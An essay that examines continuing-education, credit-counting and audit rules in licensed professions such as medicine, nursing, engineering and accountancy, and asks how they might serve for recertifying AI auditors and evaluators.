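# Continuing-education requirements in licensed professions as a model for recertifying AI auditors and evaluators

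## Licensing, continuing education and the people who audit AI

Continuing education is the learning that practitioners do to stay competent after they qualify. Many nurses, doctors, engineers and accountants must complete a set number of hours of approved education in each renewal period or risk losing the right to practise. American states began to impose such rules around 1970, and other countries have their own versions. Most people who audit and test artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of others have no such requirement. Governments have begun to give them official tasks, and some researchers want them to hold a certificate that expires, so it matters whether the older professions' rules would work for them.

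Strictly, continuing education means formal activities run by a training provider, while continuing professional development (CPD) also includes informal, self-directed learning. *Global Forum on Quality Assurance in CE/CPD* makes this distinction but notes that people use the two terms interchangeably. Medicine uses the term continuing medical education (CME), and accountancy uses continuing professional education (CPE). Iowa's accountancy rules, published by the Iowa Legislature, give a workable definition of the purpose of continuing education, which is to maintain or expand the skills a person had when first licensed, or to develop relevant new ones.

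### Licence, certification, accreditation and designation

A licence gives a person legal permission to do work that is otherwise forbidden. In the United States, each state has a board of accountancy, appointed by the governor, that decides who may practise as a certified public accountant. Most early American nursing laws, by contrast, protected only a title. According to *State Registration in America* (1916), 39 states had nursing laws in 1914, but only eight made registration compulsory. In the other 31, an unregistered woman could work as a nurse, and even call herself a trained or certified one, provided she did not use the words "Registered Nurse".

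Certification is a statement by a certifying body that a person has shown some defined competence, and it may be voluntary. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, certifies privacy specialists and makes them recertify, that is, renew the certificate, every two years. (Auditors also certify organisations, for instance a company's system for managing its AI, which is a different use of the word.)

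Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is fit to teach, certify, test or audit. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education accredits American institutions that offer courses to doctors, as *Participation of National Medical Associations in quality improvement activities* describes; it does not license the doctors who attend.

Designation also applies to organisations. A government decides that an organisation qualifies for a particular role. The current example in AI is the independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that assesses AI systems. Under a California law of September 2026, a state agency can designate an IVO that demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining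 these arrangements. An accredited body would certify individual evaluators, and an IVO would keep its designation only while its staff held current certificates. The combination matters because continuing-education hours apply to individuals, and a designated firm with excellent procedures can still send someone whose knowledge is five years old.

### How continuing education became compulsory

For most of the twentieth century, an American doctor's licence lasted for life. Robert Derbyshire, a surgeon and medical-board official in New Mexico, argued against this in a 1972 talk, later reprinted in a journal (Derbyshire, *Relicensure for Continued Practice* (2003)). He cited a colleague, Millis, who had observed that the lag between a scientific discovery and its clinical use had shrunk from about a generation to months. If so, doctors' knowledge went out of date within their careers, and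 the minimum that a competent doctor had to know kept rising.

An entrance examination cannot ensure that practitioners keep their knowledge current, because they take it only once. A 1971 federal report called initial licensing a much weaker guarantee against professional obsolescence than against unqualified entrants. The Institute of Medicine's *Redesigning Continuing Education in the Health Professions* (2010) likewise stated that a first licence establishes minimum competence but does not guarantee that it will last. Patients and clients can rarely tell whether a surgeon's or an accountant's knowledge is current, and outsiders' inability to judge practitioners is much of the reason for licensing them.

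The push for continuing education came from politics. By the late 1960s the federal government was paying for a good deal of medical care, and doctors expected it to want some control over quality in return. In 1967 a presidential commission suggested relicensing doctors periodically, based on either continuing education or an examination in their specialty. Accountants had similar worries. At the 1968 meeting of the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, according to its centenary history (NASBA, 2007), one speaker warned that legislatures had already imposed continuing education on medical practitioners and would do the same to accountants who did nothing. The claim was premature for physicians, at least, since no state required it of them until 1971.

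Accountants adopted continuing-education requirements first. Iowa's board adopted one in 1968. To renew a licence in 1972, an accountant had to have completed 120 hours from 1969 to 1971, and nearly 98 percent met the requirement. Twelve states had a requirement by 1974, and by 2010 the Institute of Medicine counted 52 of 54 American jurisdictions with one.

New Mexico was the first state to require continuing education for doctors, under a law that took effect on 18 June 1971. The American Academy of General Practice had required it of its members since 1947, and the Oregon Medical Association had recently followed. New Mexico's reformers thought a membership rule too weak, because a fifth of the state's doctors did not belong to the medical society and expelled members could still practise. They went to the legislature instead, where an amendment to delete the word "mandatory" failed by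 a single vote. The medical board then set the requirement at 120 hours every three years. Most states now have a similar rule, according to the Michigan State Medical Society's *Rethinking Continuing Medical Education* (2026), though the amounts vary widely.

Sources differ on when California began requiring continuing education for nurses. *Current Continuing Professional Education Practice among Malaysian Nurses* gives 1971, and adds that the American Nurses Association backed compulsory education for relicensure in 1973. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Continuing Education for License Renewal* (2010) gives 1 July 1978 as the date the requirement took effect. Both dates could be right if the legislature acted in 1971 and enforcement began seven years later, but 1978 is the safer date for when nurses had to comply.

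Continuing-education requirements cover different periods, though people often call them annual. NASBA's 1972 guidelines called for an average of 40 hours a year, but Iowa counted hours over three years. The California Board of Registered Nursing asks for 30 hours every two years. *Accreditation in India* (Das, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2011 national resolution that set 30 hours every five years for doctors, although only nine of 26 state medical councils had made re-registration mandatory. The same 30 hours therefore averages 15 a year for a Californian nurse and six for an Indian doctor. Professions also differ in what they accept as an hour.

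Re-examination was an alternative to counting hours of continuing education. Someone suggested it for accountants at NASBA's 1968 meeting. New Mexico's committee considered it for doctors and rejected it as "drastic and impractical", even though its lawyers thought it constitutional. Florida let accountants choose between a test and continuing education, and they much preferred continuing education. Hour requirements probably won partly because practitioners would tolerate them. Even so, 57 percent of the 933 physicians in a 1971 survey called relicensure unnecessary.

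Doubts about whether required hours of continuing education work are as old as the mandates. Critics dismissed the practice as collecting "Brownie Points". Medical educators told Derbyshire that nobody had shown continuing education to improve patient care, and he admitted that he had no proof and was relying on his own observation. A colleague named Mueller objected that good performers generally went to the sessions, while poor ones stayed away and practised in isolation. Compulsion would at least make the poor performers attend, but it would not make them better doctors unless the sessions changed how people practised. Mueller thought the evidence for that was far from clear and preferred to examine a doctor's work.

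### Auditing practices and testing models

Third-party work on AI consists mainly of auditing and evaluation. An AI auditor is a person or firm that checks an AI system, or its developer's practices, against stated criteria on behalf of others. An AI evaluator designs, runs or interprets tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. The jobs overlap, and many organisations do both. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and practitioners, asks developers to let evaluators examine both their systems and their training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices.

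The terminology is not settled either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines evidence to give assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets the applicable standards. A test result can be part of that evidence but not all of it, because even a flawless test of a model would miss risks that come from how the company stores the model or decides to release it.

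Someone auditing a company's practices needs to know how to read governance records, interview staff, check security controls and trace claims to their source, as financial and information-technology auditors do. The auditor also needs to understand AI well enough to notice when a safeguard is weak even though its records are in order.

Testing a model is closer to laboratory work. The skills that Kalkar and colleagues say an evaluation team needs include adversarial testing and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails), data analysis, controlled experiments, interviewing and knowledge of the field where people will use the system. They also want experienced evaluators to recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion, which is harder to teach in a course than a technique. Combining these skills can be demanding even for one narrow product. In one published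 account of auditing radiology software, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed.

The people who audit and evaluate AI in 2026 come from several kinds of organisation. Research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce study and test advanced models. Their staff helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did an employee of the product-testing company UL Solutions. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic later set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. Cybersecurity assessment firms also want this work.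 In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) discusses who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

Developers still hold most of the power in these arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement given the government testing, but the description is close to how the commercial market works.

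There are few evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring across the websites of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. He also points out that the chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation in this circle, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman is openly hostile to the movement that funds many of these groups, but the careers he cites are listed on the organisations' own pages. His complaint is about independence, but the small pool also raises a problem for competence, since the people best able to teach or examine evaluators are largely other evaluators and the staff of the companies they evaluate.

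### An occupation without an agreed job description

Proposals for outside scrutiny of AI disagree about what kind of institution should carry it out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes some that call for independent audits of particular uses and others that favour independent verification organisations (IVOs), a single testing body, a government approval office or assessors embedded in companies. These arrangements would need people with different training.

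In their August 2026 scoping review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with system integration audits of AI. These audits check how the parts of a system work together and with their surroundings, for example whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output. Over half of the 58 documents specified no auditor role. Those that used the word "auditor" mostly left out the person's position, qualifications and skills. Almost two-thirds described joint audits in which several roles shared responsibility, and developers took part in 46.6 percent of the audits, sometimes checking their own systems.

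Fewer than 5 percent of the 58 documents, or two at most, cited an established standard or certification. Together, the documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities. Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where outside auditors must complete training in a named quality-management standard before they can work under the American certification regime. They conclude that the AI audits look more like evaluations than traditional audits.

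The review covers an early literature. Its searches date from November 2024, drew mainly on academic databases and left out the published standards of the main international bodies. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying one. Firms that audit AI for paying clients may well define their roles more carefully than academic proposals do. But as of late 2026, although certificates in AI governance exist, Kalkar and colleagues report that there are still no criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators.

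When Iowa introduced continuing-education hours for accountants and New Mexico did so for doctors, both professions already had a defined job, an entrance examination and a board that could take away licences. AI evaluators would be getting hour requirements without much of that structure. For the requirements to keep them competent, somebody would have to establish what an evaluator needs to know, and courses would have to teach it before it went out of date. Attendance would also have to change how people test systems, including people who would never have signed up by choice.

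## How professions count hours and approve course providers

Each profession defines its own unit of continuing education. American doctors usually earn credits defined by the American Medical Association (AMA), which created them in 1968 to decide who qualified for a voluntary award. State licensing boards, hospitals and specialty boards later accepted them too. AMA (2017) sets one credit at 60 minutes of formal interaction between teachers and doctors, with time rounded to the nearest quarter of an hour. Doctors claim credit only for the time they took part.

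Engineers count professional development hours. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) drafts rules that state boards can adopt or adapt. Its *Model Rules* (2023) define an hour of credit as at least 50 minutes of a course or activity, but a course cannot earn more hours than it lasted by the clock. Accountants also use 50 minutes, under a joint standard of NASBA and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Once a group course has reached one full credit, the standard lets sponsors award fractions as small as a fifth of a credit. California's nursing regulations also treat 50 minutes as an hour.

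### The same workshop in different credits

Suppose accountants, nurses, doctors and engineers attend the same 100-minute workshop, and all their boards accept it. An accountant or a Californian nurse divides 100 by 50 and gets 2 credits. A doctor divides by 60 and rounds the result, 1.67, to the nearest quarter, which gives 1.75. An engineer's hour is also defined as 50 minutes, but the credit can't exceed the actual clock time, so the engineer gets at most 1.67 hours. A British nurse who logs the actual time would also record 1.67.

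The differences grow if the same people teach the workshop. NCEES doubles the credit for teaching, so the engineer earns about 3.33 hours, though only for the first presentation. Accountants can claim 2 credits for presenting and up to 4 more for preparation, for a maximum of 6. Doctors used to get two credits for each hour they presented. Since January 2023, according to the AMA, they can claim up to four, so 100 minutes of original material is worth up to 6.75 credits after rounding. The AMA justifies the higher rate by the learning that goes into preparing a talk, but it calculates the credit from the length of the talk, regardless of how long the doctor spent preparing.

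Self-study has no timetable to measure. Medical course providers usually estimate its length from the average time that a small sample of doctors takes to finish. Accountancy sponsors can run a similar pilot test or use a formula:

credits = (words ÷ 180 + minutes of audio and video + 1.85 × number of questions) ÷ 50

A 9,000-word text with 20 questions counts as 50 minutes of reading and 37 minutes of answering, or about 1.7 credits before rounding. Fast and slow readers receive the same credit. The accountant must also score at least 70 percent on a final test, which someone who attends a lecture does not have to take.

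### How many hours, and in what

The NCEES (2024) standard for engineers is 15 hours per calendar year, including at least one on ethics. Texas is moving to a two-year cycle, so the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (TBPELS), which required 15 hours for licences expiring in June 2026, will require 30 at the next renewal in 2028. Engineers record their courses on TBPELS's *CEP Log*, which allows at most five hours of self-study per cycle.

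Nurses in Britain need 35 hours of continuing education, of which 20 must be "participatory", according to *What is revalidation*, a guide from the national regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council. RCNi's *Revalidation*, a careers article for nurses, explains that the period is three years and that participatory learning means interacting with other professionals. Nurses can therefore count no more than 15 hours of reading or working alone toward the 35.

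| Practitioners | Hours and period | Minutes per credit | Required subjects | Self-study | Carry-over | Teaching and publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses, California | 30 in two years | 50 | One hour on implicit bias for new licensees; six on older patients for some nurse practitioners | No limit | None | No set rate |
| Nurses, UK | 35 in three years | Clock time | None fixed | At most 15 hours | None | No set rate |
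| Doctors, California, using AMA credits | 50 in two years | 60 | A fifth on older patients for some general practitioners | Counts if an accredited provider certifies it | None | Up to 4 per hour taught; 10 per article |
| Engineers, NCEES standard | 15 a year | 50, up to clock time | One hour on ethics | No limit | None | Double for teaching; 10 per peer-reviewed paper |
| Engineers, Texas | 15 at the June 2026 renewal, then 30 in two years | One contact hour | One hour on ethics, then two | At most 5 hours per cycle | Allowed under the one-year cycle | Own schedule |
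| Accountants, California | 80 in two years, at least 20 in each year | 50 | Four hours on ethics; half the total on technical subjects | Must end in a test | None | Presentation time plus up to twice that for preparation |

If every credit has the shortest permitted length, a Californian accountant studies for about 33 clock hours a year, a Californian doctor for 25, an engineer under the NCEES standard for 15, a Californian nurse for 12.5 and a British nurse for just under 12. Accountants' knowledge is unlikely to go out of date nearly three times as fast as nurses', so the totals seem to result more from custom and negotiation than from estimates of how much learning each job needs. An AI certifying body would therefore have little reason to copy any one of them.

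Some American states do not require engineers to complete continuing-education hours. The NCEES state-by-state listing shows no requirement for engineers in California, Colorado or Connecticut, although California does require hours from nurses, doctors and accountants. Washington has no requirement for engineers but requires land surveyors to complete 30 hours every two years. The listing omits Arizona, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont, so it does not give a full count of states without a requirement.

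States also differ on whether surplus hours count towards the next period. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Licensees choosing to use the NCEES Calendar Year Continuing Professional Competency (CPC)*, an engineer can either complete 30 hours over two years and carry over up to 15, or complete 15 every calendar year and carry over none. Tennessee stopped letting engineers carry hours over in 2023. Carry-over helps people whose work comes in bursts, but it also lets people renew a licence partly with courses from the previous period. That does little harm where the subject changes slowly, but in AI testing, a course from three years earlier could describe methods that nobody uses any more.

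Texas's five-hour limit on self-study was a third of the old annual requirement, but it will be a sixth of the new two-year one unless the board raises it. This reduction looks unplanned. Self-study is also defined loosely enough to include watching a recording of a board meeting, as TBPELS (2025) told engineers in its newsletter. Iowa and Wisconsin instead limit online learning, to 10 and 17 of their 30 hours respectively. Limits on online courses are based on the assumption that people learn better in person, but the rules include no way to test it.

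### What counts as learning

Practitioners choose most of their own courses. Florida's engineers need 18 hours every two years. Four must be in their technical area of practice, one in ethics and one in state law, and the other 12 can cover any topic relevant to engineering. Illinois is much stricter and requires 27 of its 30 hours to be technical.

Some rules tie course subjects to the work a person does. California nurse practitioners who provide primary care must spend six of their 30 hours on the care of older people if more than a quarter of their patients are 65 or over. The state's general internists and family doctors have a similar rule. California accountants who carry out audits need 24 hours in accounting and auditing and another four on fraud. Without such rules, people could fill their hours with subjects they enjoy or already know.

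Florida also requires engineers who design buildings to take at least an hour on the building code every time the state publishes a new edition. Most requirements follow a fixed schedule and would demand the same learning however much the code had changed. Florida's approach seems better suited to AI evaluation than an annual total, since a new kind of model or a newly discovered flaw in a test can matter more than how much time has passed.

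Boards make some odd choices about which subjects count as relevant. The California Board of Registered Nursing accepts courses in statistics, conversational foreign languages, assertiveness and how to set up a nursing business. It refuses yoga, weight loss, self-awareness and "changes in attitude". It also refuses basic resuscitation courses, because continuing education should go beyond what a nurse needed to know to get the licence, though it accepts courses that train people to teach resuscitation. Newly licensed nurses are exempt from the 30 hours for their first two years, but the legislature set one compulsory subject for them in a 2021 law, which requires an hour on implicit bias.

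In engineering, the NCEES model rule gives no credit for regular duties, and in medicine the AMA gives none for what a doctor happens to learn from clinical experience, mentoring or sitting on a committee. British nurses have more latitude. RCNi's article lists mentorship, peer review and even learning at the bedside as activities that can count as participatory, provided that nurses analyse and reflect on their everyday practice. The certifying body's choice between these approaches would matter a good deal for AI evaluators, who may learn more from taking apart an unfamiliar model than from any course. But if it credited everyday work, nearly everyone working in the field would meet the requirement without doing anything extra.

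The exchange rates for university courses differ even more than the definitions of an hour. One semester unit is worth 15 contact hours to a Californian nurse and 45 hours to an engineer under the NCEES rule. NCEES assumes 15 classes with an hour of teaching and two hours of homework each. The nursing board's figure matches the teaching time alone. Neither seems unreasonable, but the same course covers half of the nurse's two-year requirement and three times the engineer's annual one. (The surplus is no use to an engineer who follows the NCEES standard, which has no carry-over.)

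Other activities earn flat rates that have little to do with the time they take. An engineer earns 10 hours, or two-thirds of a year's requirement, for a peer-reviewed paper or a patent, and five for an article in a trade magazine. A doctor earns 10 credits for being the first or last author of a journal article or for writing examination questions, three for reviewing a journal manuscript, and half a credit for looking up a clinical question in an approved database. Flat rates give people credit for what they learn by producing things, which would suit a field where much of the new knowledge is in papers and software. But when credits no longer measure time, the rates become arbitrary, so that 20 database searches earn a doctor as much as one published paper.

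### How an organisation becomes an approved provider

The AMA at first approved course providers itself. In 1981 it and six other organisations, including the American Hospital Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards, set up the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) to take over the job. The ACCME examines each provider, which then decides which of its own courses deserve credit. State medical societies recognised by the ACCME can also accredit providers.

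An organisation applying for the first time must show that it is eligible and must already have run some educational activities for reviewers to inspect. It then writes a self-study report describing how it finds gaps in doctors' knowledge or practice, plans courses to fill them and assesses the results. Reviewers request the files on a sample of its courses and check them against the report. Trained volunteers interview its staff. A review committee makes a recommendation, and the ACCME's board decides.

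A successful newcomer receives provisional accreditation for two years. After that, the normal term is four years, or six for a provider that also meets more demanding criteria. The ACCME puts a provider with serious shortcomings on probation and withdraws its accreditation if it does not show that it has corrected them. The AMA can separately stop a provider from awarding AMA credits, even if the provider is still accredited by the ACCME.

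Accredited providers must identify the educational need behind each course, suit the content to the doctors attending, and assess whether those doctors learned what the course set out to teach. The AMA requires them to certify the course for credit before it takes place. They must also keep records of the credits for at least six years. But the provider designs the assessment, and the provider can meet the ACCME's requirement to look for change by measuring what doctors know how to do, without checking what they do in practice. Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that a course had a purpose and an honest organiser, but weak evidence that doctors treat patients differently afterwards.

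According to a 2023 AMA brief, the AMA owns the credit system, takes part in the accreditation process and is itself one of more than 1,500 accredited providers. It keeps the credit rules and its own courses in separate departments. That separation is manageable in a profession with hundreds of thousands of members but would be harder in AI evaluation, where few people work.

### Keeping companies out of the classroom

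Drug and device manufacturers have an obvious reason to teach doctors about their products, and the money to do it. Under the ACCME's Standards for Integrity and Independence, which took effect in January 2022, companies whose main business is making, marketing or selling healthcare products for patients cannot become accredited providers. Their owners and employees generally cannot plan or teach accredited courses either, with narrow exceptions such as a technician who demonstrates how to use a device safely without recommending when to use it.

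Other teachers and planners may have links to industry, but they must disclose every financial relationship they have had with such companies in the previous 24 months, however small. The provider identifies which relationships are relevant to the course, takes steps to keep them from influencing the content (such as having an independent person review the slides) and tells the audience about them before the course begins.

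Companies can still pay for accredited education. The provider must sign a written agreement with the company and keep control of the topic, speakers and spending. It must also tell learners where the money came from, without showing the company's logo. At live events, companies cannot market products in the teaching room during a session or within 30 minutes before or after it.

These rules probably do more to prevent crude promotion than subtler influence. A company barred from writing lectures can still choose which subjects to fund, so subjects without a product to sell may get fewer courses. Applying the employee ban to AI would also exclude developers' staff, who are among the few people able to teach evaluators.

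### Registries, provider numbers and personal judgement

In accountancy, NASBA runs a national list of approved course sponsors, the National Registry of CPE Sponsors. A sponsor submits sample course materials, and NASBA checks them against standards it issues jointly with the AICPA. Those standards require learning objectives, qualified authors and a technical review by someone who did not write the course. For live online sessions, sponsors must monitor attendance by prompting participants to respond at least three times per credit. Sponsors renew their registration every year. Each state board decides whether a sponsor must be on the registry for its courses to count, and whether being on it is enough.

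In *Apply for a Continuing Education Provider Number*, the California Board of Registered Nursing explains that it approves providers, not individual courses, though it expects course content and instructors to meet state regulations. It warns nurses that approval does not mean it endorses what a provider teaches. Nurses must check for themselves that a provider's number is still active, because courses taken from a provider with an expired number earn no credit.

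Many engineering boards, including those in Alaska, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, approve neither courses nor providers in advance. An engineer in West Virginia decides what is relevant and claims the hours, then has to produce records and defend the claim if the board audits it. Under the NCEES model rule, boards have the final say over credit, but engineers determine how much credit to claim for their publications and patents.

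Who decides whether an activity counts can vary within a profession. In Minnesota, nurses are responsible for determining whether an activity meets the requirement, according to the Minnesota Board of Nursing's *Continuing Education*. Florida lets engineers choose most of their courses but requires them to take the hour on state law from an approved provider. Doctors can award themselves Category 2 credits for reading, research or discussions with colleagues that they judge worthwhile, and they keep the only record. Some boards accept these credits for part of their requirement, while others accept only Category 1 credits, which accredited providers or the AMA award.

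Prior approval protects practitioners who cannot tell a good course from a bad one, and it gives the board one organisation to sanction when a course turns out to be worthless. It is also slow and favours providers that can afford the paperwork. If evaluators discovered that a popular test was broken and explained the flaw to colleagues two days later, the AMA's rule against retrospective approval would deny the session Category 1 credit unless an accredited provider had certified it beforehand. An engineer could log the same session without prior approval, but the engineer also benefits from interpreting relevance generously, and most boards would see the claim only if they selected that person for an audit.

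### Counting hours or showing competence

All these systems mostly measure what practitioners put in. International Education Standard 7 (IES 7), which the International Federation of Accountants applies to its member bodies, lets each body use an input-based approach, an output-based approach or both. The input-based approach sets an amount of learning, usually in hours. Under the output-based approach, accountants show that they have developed or maintained the competence their role needs, with evidence such as an examination result, an assessment by a colleague or supervisor, or work checked against a description of the role.

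Input-based requirements are easy to verify because a clerk can add up hours from attendance certificates without knowing anything about accountancy. Every practitioner faces the same requirement and can tell in advance whether a course will count. Earlier versions of IES 7 set a minimum of 120 hours over three years, at least half of them verifiable, for professional bodies that chose this approach. But hours record only exposure to teaching, so two people can earn the same credits from a course even if one of them paid no attention.

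Output measures assess what the public cares about, and they do not make experts sit through lessons on what they already know. But they are harder to run, because someone has to define competence for each role, find assessors who can recognise it and keep those assessors consistent. An output system can also become less demanding than counting hours where practitioners write their own development plans and judge their own progress, because outsiders have nothing to check.

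Some regulators have moved away from minimum hours, while others have adopted them. Alberta's engineering regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), used to make its members report activities against a minimum number of hours. It replaced this with set learning modules and a plan in which each engineer evaluates their own competence every year (APEGA, 2025). The modules are still an input, so the change is only partly a move towards outputs. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales had relied on members to decide how much development they needed, but in November 2023 it introduced minimum hours that depend on a member's role, some of which must be verifiable.

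A combined approach tries to keep the convenience of counting hours while adding some evidence of effect. The British nursing requirement does this to a degree, because nurses submit written reflections and feedback on their practice along with their 35 hours. The AMA's performance improvement activities are more ambitious. Doctors first measure part of their own practice against a chosen standard, typically by reviewing patients' charts. They then make a change and, after a useful interval, measure again. The first stage earns five credits, the first two earn 10, and all three earn 20, which is two-fifths of a Californian doctor's two-year requirement.

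AI evaluators could do something similar by re-running an old evaluation, comparing their conclusions with what later emerged about the model, and changing their methods where they missed something. However, doctors get all 20 AMA credits for finishing the stages, even if their second set of charts looks no better than the first.

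## How regulators check compliance and renew a licence

Regulators cannot watch practitioners study, so they renew licences and certificates on indirect evidence. Many American boards accept practitioners' declarations and later check a small random sample of them. In other systems a colleague confirms the records, a senior doctor makes a recommendation, the practitioner sits an examination, or an inspector reviews the work. The checks generally cost more the closer they come to observing the work.

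| Check | Example | What the checker sees | Who bears most of the cost | What failure leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration and random audit | American engineers | Attendance certificates | Practitioners, and board staff for the few they audit | A fine, suspension or extra hours |
| Confirmation by a colleague | British nurses | Records of practice, learning, feedback and reflection | Nurses and their managers | Registration expires |
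| Recommendation by a responsible officer | British doctors | Yearly appraisals and the employer's information about the doctor | Doctors, appraisers and employers | Deferral or loss of licence |
| Re-examination | American specialists in internal medicine | Knowledge | Doctors and the examining board | A year's grace, then loss of certificate |
| Inspection of work | American auditors and airline pilots | Audit files or flying | Firms, airlines and inspectors | Corrective action, or removal from duty |

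### Self-declaration and random audit

Florida's engineers renew their licences every two years by declaring that they have completed 18 hours of continuing education. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Rule 61G15-22.006*, last amended in July 2024, they must also open a free tracking account with NCEES and upload their credits to it. An engineer who certifies that the account exists can renew before anyone checks its contents.

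The Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) audits a sample of engineers after the renewal deadline. FBPE's *Continuing Education audits* puts the sample at just over 3 percent of the state's 43,000-plus engineers. Audited engineers must send proof of their credits, normally certificates from course providers, which they must keep for four years. In the previous two-year period, the board audited 1,263 engineers and opened cases against 152 of them, or 12 percent, because they could not produce records or did not reply. The penalty for a first violation ranges from a reprimand and a $1,000 fine to a one-year suspension, two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and the engineer also pays for the investigation.

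The failure rate was similar in 2017. Bracken, a former chair of the board, reported in *CE Audit* that 112 of 1,051 audited engineers were out of compliance. Bracken found this very surprising and estimated that some 3,000 engineers in the state might have renewed without proof that they had done their hours. Both audits checked paperwork, though, so some of those who failed may have attended every course and lost the certificates.

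An engineer who never does the hours is unlikely to face an audit soon. If a board audits a fraction p of its licensees in each renewal cycle, a non-complier escapes one audit with probability 1 − p, and n audits in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting caught within n cycles is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a board draws each sample independently and an audit always exposes missing hours, auditing 5 percent of licensees per cycle gives a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, chance of catching someone who never complies within three cycles. At Florida's audit rate of 3 percent, the chance is about 9 percent over three cycles, which last six years. A Florida engineer who never took a course would have to renew 23 times, over 46 years, before the chance of being caught passed one half. To catch half of all non-compliers within three cycles, a board would need to audit about 21 percent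 of licensees each cycle.

The fine does little to change this. A 3 percent chance of paying $1,000 costs a non-complier $30 per cycle on average, which is probably less than the price of 18 hours of courses and the time to attend them. Engineers who comply are more likely to do so out of honesty or fear of suspension than to avoid the fine.

Florida has some inexpensive ways to improve its chances of catching engineers who haven't completed their continuing education. Engineers who fail one audit automatically go into the next, and according to Bracken a second failure in a row brings at least a one-year suspension and can end in revocation. The board also checks continuing education whenever it investigates an engineer for something else, and it can use attendance data from course providers. Engineers now upload their credits to a common system, so the board could in principle check all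 of them by computer.

The Texas Administrative Code's *Continuing Education and Audits*, which covers behavioural health professionals, requires a computer to select 5 percent of licensees for audit each month. If that means 5 percent of all licensees, a practitioner has a 71 percent chance of being audited at least once in two years. If it means 5 percent of those whose licences are due for renewal that month, the chance is 5 percent per renewal.

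Under the California Code of Regulations' *Audit and Sanctions for Noncompliance*, the state medical board audits a random sample of doctors each year but cannot audit the same doctor more than once in four years. Doctors renew every two years, so one who has just been audited can expect not to be audited at the next renewal. A doctor who is short of hours must make them up in the following two-year period, a much milder penalty than the fine a Florida engineer faces.

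Boards usually ask for very little evidence. Under the Maryland Department of Labor's *Audits and Record Keeping*, engineers submit only completion certificates, including those for hours carried over from the previous period. Even so, some licensees fail. The California board that licenses social workers resumed random audits in 2016, and about a quarter of the first 300 or so licensees failed, according to NASW-CA News. Some had too few hours, but others failed because they had missed a compulsory course on law and ethics or had taken courses from a provider the board did not accept.

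Checking every licensee by hand can overwhelm a small board. California's board for vocational nurses and psychiatric technicians once demanded education records from more than 52,000 people but gave up after reviewing 15 percent of them, as California Healthline's *Licensing Board Calls Off Massive Audit Of Nursing Credentials* reports.

### Confirmation by a colleague

British nurses need another person to check their records. Over three years, a nurse must practise for at least 450 hours, collect five pieces of feedback and write five reflective accounts, in addition to completing the required hours of continuing education. The nurse discusses the accounts with another nurse, midwife or nursing associate. A "confirmer" then checks the evidence and signs a form confirming that the nurse has met the requirements.

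The confirmer does not have to be a nurse. Lincolnshire County Council's *Nurse revalidation policy* explains that the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) prefers the line manager to do it, so that the conversation can form part of a normal appraisal. This keeps the cost down, but the line manager often needs the nurse to keep working and so has little reason to find fault with the records.

The Royal College of Nursing's *Revalidation requirements* tells confirmers not to decide whether a nurse stays on the register or is fit to practise, and to raise any such concern separately. The Nursing and Midwifery Council also says that revalidation is not an assessment of fitness to practise. A nurse who makes frequent drug errors but keeps good records could therefore meet the requirements, unless someone raised the errors through another route.

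Nurses apply to renew their registration through an online form, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) asks a few of them for more detail. It selects some at random and others by risk, based on whether they have regular appraisals and whether their line manager is also on the NMC's register. According to the NMC's *Verification*, it notifies these nurses within 24 hours of their application, and they have 21 days to respond, during which they can keep working. Staff ask about practice hours and continuing education and routinely contact the nurse's confirmer and discussion partner.

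The NMC's *Revalidation data report* (2025) shows that 240,395 of the 254,718 people due to revalidate in the year to March 2025 did so. The NMC selected 2,213 people for verification, equal to about 0.9 percent of the number who revalidated, and 2,181 of those selected went on to revalidate. The other 32 may have failed the check, retired or let their registration go.

The nurses' success rate is almost 99 percent, while 88 percent of Florida engineers got through their audit without a case against them. The nurses' rate may be higher because confirmers catch incomplete records before nurses apply. But the two regulators have different requirements, and the NMC also lets nurses supply further evidence, so the comparison is only weak evidence that confirmers help.

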